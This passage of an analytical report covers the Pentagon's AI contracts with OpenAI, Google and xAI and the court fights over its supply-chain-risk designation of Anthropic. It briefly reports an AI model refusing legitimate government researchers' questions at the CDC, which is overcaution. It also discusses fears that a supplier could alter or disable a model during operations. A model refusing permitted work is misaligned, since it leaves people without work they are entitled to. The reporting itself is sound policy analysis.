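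Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause, which fits Hegseth's January instruction to use models without constraints on lawful military work. How alarming the clause is depends on what "minimal" meant. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks it probably meant few safeguards or none. A milder reading is that intelligence analysts have lawful reasons to ask about explosives, attacks and weapons, and would get little use from a model built to refuse the public's questions on those subjects. The document does not describe the requests or set a rate. OpenAI had said in February that it would not remove key safeguards to make its models perform better on national-security work, but this clause could have required it to remove them.

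Khlaaf's second objection applies whatever the contract says. She worries that private companies now make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including which guardrails constrain a military. Defenders of the lawful-use term also see these decisions as the state's responsibility, but conclude that the companies should have less say.

### Who decides what a limit means

Suppliers routinely restrict how the government may use their products. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the seller's usage policy is the starting point, and in an other transaction agreement the two sides negotiate the terms, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). An AI company can therefore obtain a limit that binds the Pentagon. Anthropic asked for limits that would have barred certain uses even if the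 Pentagon considered them lawful.

OpenAI's original clauses instead refer to existing law and Pentagon policy, so their reach depends on how much that law and policy forbid. The blogger inrearkansas argues in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that "all lawful purposes" covers nearly everything in national-security work, because only a few statutes, such as the ban on chemical and biological weapons, restrict the military's choice of weapons. No law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but lets officials decide what is appropriate. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* adds that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules itself.

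OpenAI says the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. On this reading, if the Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09 next year to drop a safeguard, the 2023 version would still govern OpenAI's models, so the clause would be a real restriction. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law that this reading appears to be wrong. Tillipman is more cautious. She notes that the contract gives the directive's date, which offers OpenAI some support, but that the answer depends on unpublished wording about whether later amendments apply. OpenAI's head of national security has said that the company meant the law at the time of signing, but one side's intention does not settle what a contract means.

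The 2 March wording is firmer, but Tillipman finds two weaknesses in it. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which could either reinforce the ban or make it depend on the Pentagon's view of the law. It also forbids only *intentional* domestic surveillance. If analysts used the system to study a foreign network and the system also profiled Americans, the Pentagon could argue that nobody had intended to monitor them.

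The Pentagon has serious reasons for wanting to interpret the limits itself. A supplier with that power could cut off a system mid-operation, and it would be overruling officials who answer to an elected government. Altman made a similar case when he told staff that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its views on whether a military action was a good idea. A limit that restates the law still has some value. OpenAI could not ordinarily sue over a violation of a stranger's constitutional rights, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own contract.

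### Checks and remedies on a classified network

To enforce a limit, a company has to know that someone has crossed it. OpenAI's best protection here is technical. It says that running the models in its own cloud deployment lets it check "independently" that its limits hold. A classifier can stop a forbidden request before anything happens, which no court can do. Tillipman notes the irony that the Pentagon objected to a private company constraining the military, then signed an agreement that appears to give OpenAI considerable control over the system in practice.

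None of the published clauses settles who would prevail if a classifier blocked a request that Pentagon lawyers considered lawful. OpenAI could cite its "full discretion" over the safety stack, and the Pentagon could cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes. Altman described the arrangement as one that depends on goodwill. He hoped OpenAI would have the best models, so that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to promise the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

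OpenAI argues that its agreement's cloud-only rule prevents its models from being used in fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device itself. A researcher at Google DeepMind similarly told Fortune that today's language models are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. But a model in a distant data centre can still help choose targets for people or other machines to attack. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. Anthropic's model reached the military through Palantir's software, which may partly explain his uncertainty. OpenAI deploys its models directly,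 so it should be better able to see how they are used.

If OpenAI found a violation, its stated remedy would be to terminate the contract. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier in dispute must usually keep working and seek money later. Other transaction agreements fall outside the law that governs those disputes, so OpenAI has only the procedures it negotiated. Tillipman complained in March that OpenAI had not named the type of contract. The Intercept's papers largely resolve that question by showing that the classified deployment is an amendment to the 2025 prototype agreement, but the terms on disputes remain unpublished.

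Termination also comes too late to prevent the use that prompted it, and the government may not accept it. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. OpenAI could afford to lose the revenue, which is tiny compared with the rest of its business, but what happened to Anthropic is a greater deterrent to terminating. Tillipman argues that companies afraid of a supply-chain-risk designation will accept weak terms, including terms that are bad for the government. OpenAI told officials that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

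### What is known of Google's and xAI's terms

Google's agreement became public in late April, when The Information reported its leaked wording. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes the central clause. The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and target selection without proper human oversight. The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

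Google's duty to adjust its filters settles, in the government's favour, the question that OpenAI's published clauses leave open. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that Google would have to remove a safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He also found no contractual guarantee against mass domestic surveillance in Google's terms, whereas OpenAI seemed to have one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock acknowledged that the comparison is limited because less of OpenAI's contract is public, and other clauses may undermine the ones the company chose to show.

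Google says it remains committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000, compared with the 4,000 who had opposed Project Maven. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google still turns down some military work, though it has largely given up control over how its AI is used under the classified agreement. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

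xAI's contract is the least visible of the three. A defence official confirmed to Axios in February that the company had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. Axios had already reported that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI did not answer Axios's questions, and neither side has published the terms. Similar language applies to Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, according to Nolan.

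### GenAI.mil and everyday use

Most Pentagon staff use these models through GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. Michael counted only 80,000 AI users across the department in December 2025, the month GenAI.mil opened. The platform passed one million unique users within two months, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It had 1.3 million by May and, according to a War Department notice, 1.6 million by late June. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer reported more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

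Most of these figures count everyone who has ever used the platform. But on 12 June, Michael spoke of 1.5 million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Two weeks later, the official total of people who had ever used GenAI.mil was 1.6 million, so nearly all of them would have had to use it daily, unless Michael was also counting other AI tools. The September figure is the most informative because it covers a fixed period. It would mean that more than half of a workforce of about 3.5 million used the platform that week.

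Some of this growth reflects orders to use the platform. When it opened, Hegseth wrote to all staff that he expected them to log in and use AI "every single day", according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The Navy and Marine Corps required their organisations to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April. User counts therefore don't show how many people find the platform useful.

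On 31 August the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its GenAI platform. It had announced the ChatGPT partnership in February. Models must first pass security testing that involves the NSA, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). An official suggested using Gemini for searches and ChatGPT for text-heavy work. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*) that ChatGPT Mil can keep files from a months-long project together and handle repetitive tasks such as travel forms. OpenAI says the data stays inside the government's systems and is not used to train its public models.

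The department has offered some evidence that the tools save time. It told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete set of exercise orders in six weeks, a job that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. An Army captain whose team builds AI agents alongside soldiers said that one agent had cut a cybersecurity task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These are large gains, but the claims come from the department and the people who built the tools, and they don't include figures on errors or the time spent checking the results.

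MeriTalk also reports a risk specific to a platform of this size. Garrett Lee, who sells security software for Broadcom, described an AI system with access to separate records on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments. Even if each file were properly protected, a user could ask which units would struggle over the next 60 days, and the system could combine the files into an assessment of the military's weak points. No single document would contain that assessment, and it would be very valuable to an adversary.

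Pentagon and OpenAI officials say they do not intend to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, wants to extend the platform to higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Much less is public about the models already on classified networks. When the Pentagon announced the May agreements, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* noted that it was unclear when the tools would arrive or how the military would use them. In the clearest account, relayed by Ubirata Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, former officials and contractors told the BBC that analysts used Palantir's Maven system to feed satellite images and drone footage into language models, which helped identify targets and write summaries for commanders. Claude did much of this work during the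 Iran war, and OpenAI's tools later spread in parts of the military.

### Warren's questions and the choices before Congress

Senator Warren's letter of 6 July asked for information that the May announcement had left out: the full contract language for all eight companies, an explanation of any differences between the contracts, and confirmation that OpenAI's terms had not changed since February. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies terms that it had refused Anthropic, which would make the dispute with Anthropic look less like a matter of principle.

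Warren also asked whether AI helps choose targets, how the Pentagon checks the results, whether AI analyses bulk data on Americans, and whether the contracts permit *incidental* surveillance, in which the military collects Americans' information while pursuing something else. The last question concerns the gap that Tillipman found in the word "intentionally".

She also asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had no public model, and whether officials had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives. The letter contains no evidence that they had. The lack of a public model does not prove favouritism, because a company can show a buyer a model it has not released, but it does make the selection criteria worth knowing.

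Warren set a deadline of 20 July and asked for unclassified answers where possible. She wrote that earlier congressional requests, including her own letter of 23 March, had produced no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use wording.

Congress could also set the limits by statute, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from and which a supplier could not bargain away. In late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that lawmakers were far from passing such rules, though advocates hoped to add some to the annual defence policy bill. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wanted more openness about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons,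 arguing that human operators need at least a few seconds to think if they are to do more than rubber-stamp decisions.

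## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the court rulings on it

Congress has not set legal limits on military AI, so Anthropic asked the Pentagon to agree by contract not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and in March 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

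### Claude's early place in military systems

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 for "various military operations", according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Much of the public information about the relationship comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. From March 2025, the military used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, on partners' platforms such as Palantir's. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

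Anthropic's terms gave these customers more freedom than the public has, letting them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* argues that such exceptions, together with chief executive Dario Amodei's belief in using AI to defend democracies, made the company a favoured supplier. But the military terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

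These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or switch off a model after the Pentagon had installed it. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored each prompt for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If OpenAI's account of its filters is right, the Pentagon accepted more technical control from OpenAI than Anthropic ever had.

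### Negotiations over the two limits

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and accept a lawful-use term covering the department and its contractors. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept the two bans. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Lin, who read the emails, called the private talks respectful.

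Amodei defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law did not foresee, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He defended the ban on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could be grave. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but not the one to surveillance, which is partly about the law. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

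The Pentagon had two specific complaints. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations.

The other complaint concerned an Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with a defence software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The record in Lin's court did not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or ethics. Michael did not name any step Anthropic took to stop this use, and Amodei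 told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

The argument had also become public in January, when Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later gave the court an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the lawful-use term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply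 what it considers essential to national defence. The threats were inconsistent, since they implied both that Claude was a danger to the military and that the military could not do without it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

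### The designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a firm selling boots to the Army could not use Claude for its own bookkeeping.

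The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed within days.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters the next day, each citing a different law. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

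### Two laws and two definitions of risk

Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code dates from the defence policy act for 2011. Congress feared that global supply chains could bring counterfeit parts and malicious code into military systems. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems, but not from other agencies' work or from unrelated business with military contractors. The secretary must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

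Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to purchasing across the government. The two laws share some wording but differ on who creates the risk and what that person does. Hegseth found an "urgent national security interest" that let him act immediately, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
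|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |

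Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. It needed two because the 2018 act sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, where a company has 60 days to file (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The California case also covered the posts by Trump and Hegseth.

On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders in the two posts, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) points out that the order did not decide whether the designation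 was legal. The order allowed the Pentagon to go on excluding Claude from its own work.

### The California ruling of 27 August

Lin decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. By then the government had narrowed its technical case against Anthropic. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he cited only the risk of hidden changes in a future version. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

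That did not satisfy section 3252, which the California court read as a law against covert attacks. Anthropic had stated its limits openly for years. Lin wrote that "an IT vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or insisting on contract terms. She argued that the government's reading would let a secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult.

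She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. A company that claims retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government must then prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on the posts' attacks on Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and on Michael's complaint about the press, to find that speech was a substantial reason.

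The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the lawful-use term without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so in Lin's view accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have prevented the designation. The second reason is weaker because it fits poorly with the ultimatum of 24 February, which offered Anthropic a way to avoid the designation by accepting the term.

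Regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon used one by Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters, none of which discussed less intrusive measures. The Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, although the company could have cleared up the misunderstanding about its access to installed models. Lin held that this violated Anthropic's right to due process. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". That ruling required the government to give notice before applying such a label unless it could show a need for urgency.

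The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but it never withdrew the order. Lin struck down the ban and the designation, and rejected the idea that national security is a "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

She did, however, reject Anthropic's argument that the president had violated the separation of powers, and found that five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had not made a final decision that the company could challenge under one of its claims. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

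### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The appeals court was more deferential. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and held that courts should read ambiguous wording in the government's favour where national security is at stake.

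The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in section 4713. The majority defined it as "arrange, operate, or control", as Anthropic later quoted in its petition for a rehearing. By this definition, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. RedState reports that Katsas called this manipulation a "certainty" rather than a mere risk.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion about section 3252, because the word "adversary" in that section does imply hostility.

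The majority cited two events as grounds for the Pentagon's fear that Claude might fail when needed. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. The first event is probably a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It is weak evidence about military systems, because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. It does show that a model's built-in refusals can get in the way of legitimate government work. The second event is harder to assess. If the majority meant the Maduro operation, its account conflicts with the undisputed evidence in the California case that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

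The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could control Claude Gov after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also allowed Hegseth to choose a "clean break" over the less intrusive option of slowly reviewing each system that used Claude.

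The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. It held that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly and that giving Anthropic a chance to respond afterwards was enough. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by President George H. W. Bush, dissented. She applied the common rule of legal interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. Because "or otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would have limited it to deceptive or subversive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike.

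The majority answered that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. The list also includes "extract data", which a supplier could do without malice, so the neighbouring words do not all support Henderson. Her point about the consequences is stronger, because few members of Congress in 2018 are likely to have thought they were writing a law about openly negotiated licence terms.

### Where the two courts disagree

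The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the laws are worded differently, but their findings about motive are much harder to reconcile. Both designations bear the same date and arose from the same dispute, yet one court found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial cause of the government's actions and the other found no causal link.

The judges drew opposite conclusions from similar evidence that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic criticised its position in public. The D.C. Circuit took this to mean that the Pentagon had not minded the criticism. Lin thought it showed that officials were close to a private deal while their superiors prepared a public punishment. Michael's email of 4 March supports her account, since it is hard to see why he would be close to signing with a company he had just called an "unacceptable national security threat".

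The courts may have differed partly because Lin had to rule on the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contain the most openly hostile language, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only a formal determination under section 4713.

The courts also disagreed about how much the missing procedure mattered. The majority in Washington considered the gaps harmless, reasoning that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin refused to assume this, because a secretary with accurate information might have decided differently.

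### Military dependence and the power to punish

The Pentagon's operational argument does not depend on Anthropic acting in bad faith. A commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks. Both usage limits are also open to interpretation, because lawyers could argue about how many phone records amount to mass surveillance or how much human involvement stops a weapon from being autonomous. If Anthropic has a say in the answers, its executives share in decisions that belong to elected leaders.

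The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, argued in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that a supplier able to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything, according to its summary, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Rao made a related point at the hearing in May, when she called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her remark applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, so it supports caution in general more than it supports singling out Anthropic.

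Exclusion also covers Claude where contractors have built it into products the military uses. If the Pentagon had only ended its own agreement with Anthropic, it would still have depended on Claude in those products. Lin replied that Michael's memo never gave this as a reason and that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors. Her first point is about what Hegseth had considered at the time and does not make the problem less real.

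Anthropic's supporters accept that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, but they object to penalising a company for holding out for terms in a negotiation when the penalty also affects its business with other customers. National Law Review warns that, on the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the government could designate an online software provider because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or a developer because it can push updates. Most software companies fit one of those descriptions. The main remaining safeguard is the secretary's own finding that exclusion is necessary, which the court reviews leniently.

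Such penalties can also discourage suppliers from sharing information with the government. Amodei's ban on autonomous weapons was partly a warning that Anthropic's product was not good enough for a lethal task. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements ask AI companies for this kind of information about risk, and a company that watched what happened to Anthropic may hesitate to provide it. In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work on AI at major companies argued that the measures were chilling "professional debate" about the dangers of these systems. Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

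The operational argument is a convincing reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but a poor one for the measures of 27 February, which cut off civilian agencies that had no part in any war and required military suppliers to end all business with Anthropic. The narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit left in place is harder to judge, because it applies to defence work and to the contractors through whom Claude reached the military.

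Some of these events fit the idea of soft nationalisation. Several agencies obeyed the president within hours, and the government used a security law after Anthropic refused a contract term. But the company did not give in, a court blocked the widest measures within a month, and other parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's newest model.

### Removing Claude from military work

The Pentagon kept using Claude after it had declared Anthropic a risk. Claude was in use in the conflict with Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in April by Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

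Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by requiring up to six more months of service while banning contractors from using the same product. The contradiction is real but understandable, since an army at war may decide quickly to replace a tool and still need months to do it safely. Still, the contradiction weakens the claim that the danger was too urgent to give Anthropic a few days to respond.

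The 180-day deadline passed at the start of September. That month the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Palantir's Maven Smart System. By then it had announced its eight replacement suppliers.

Contractors face a less orderly process, in which the ban is applied through contract clauses, agency directives and requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. The standard clause forbids use "as part of the performance of the contract", which National Law Review describes as unclear in practice. For example, a contractor might run its payroll on software that contains Claude, or share staff between military and commercial projects. Some firms may find it simpler to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

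The Pentagon has done little to clarify the rules. As of 19 October it had not posted a formal exclusion order on SAM.gov, which Steptoe considers necessary for a broad ban. It has also suggested that contractors may not use the excluded products on certain systems even for work outside a federal contract, a restriction that might exceed its powers under the act. This uncertainty could lead cautious firms to give up more than the law requires, partly bringing about the boycott that Hegseth had no authority to order.

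### Other agencies and Anthropic's finances

The Associated Press notes that the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Claude from the whole federal government, and Lin's order protects Anthropic from the president's wider ban. Some agencies had resumed work with the company long before either ruling. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and gave government partners access to it. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that the company called "productive and constructive". According to news reports in the California court record, the NSA and NASA had started using Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

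The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly adopting an Anthropic product even though the Pentagon had declared the company a risk. Lin counted this against the government, which offered no evidence to explain it. An intelligence agency might reasonably accept a risk in defensive cybersecurity work that a commander would not accept in combat. In June the Commerce Department also used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

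The financial harm is hard to assess, because Lin's first order blocked the broadest measures before they had been in force for a month. In that time, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model on work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

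The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin gave such figures little weight because they came after she had restored the status quo. Anthropic's growth shows that it could withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer, but not that it could have withstood a ban on dealing with every firm that sells to the military. A smaller supplier might not survive even the loss of the Pentagon's business.

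### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three-judge panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law against "hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the statute's notice and response requirements, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's earlier due process decisions, and that the panel ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

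Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek (2026), *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to deny the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Law firms read the ruling as covering ordinary commercial software, which makes the administration's position surprising.

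The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The section 4713 designation remains in force, and National Law Review advises contractors on defence programmes to treat it as an active requirement.

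## Former officials in AI companies and AI executives in the military

Anthropic had former defence officials among its advisers, but they could not prevent the Pentagon from excluding it. Its rivals have similar ties. OpenAI put a former intelligence chief on its board and later hired a former Army secretary, while the Army commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as reserve officers. Such moves can help each side learn what it needs to know, but they can also give a company private access that its competitors lack. Public records rarely show which has happened.

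### Paul Nakasone and the Cyber Command contract

General Paul Nakasone became head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command in 2018. His successor at Cyber Command took over in February 2024, according to Fast Company's *Who is Paul Nakasone, OpenAI's newest board member?*. Four months later, Nakasone joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the full board on critical decisions about the company's projects.

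OpenAI (2024) said it chose Paul Nakasone for its board to help protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data against increasingly sophisticated attacks, and to learn how AI could help hospitals, schools and banks detect intrusions. Few people know more than a former NSA director about how a foreign intelligence service would try to steal model weights. The announcement did not mention military sales, though OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses five months earlier.

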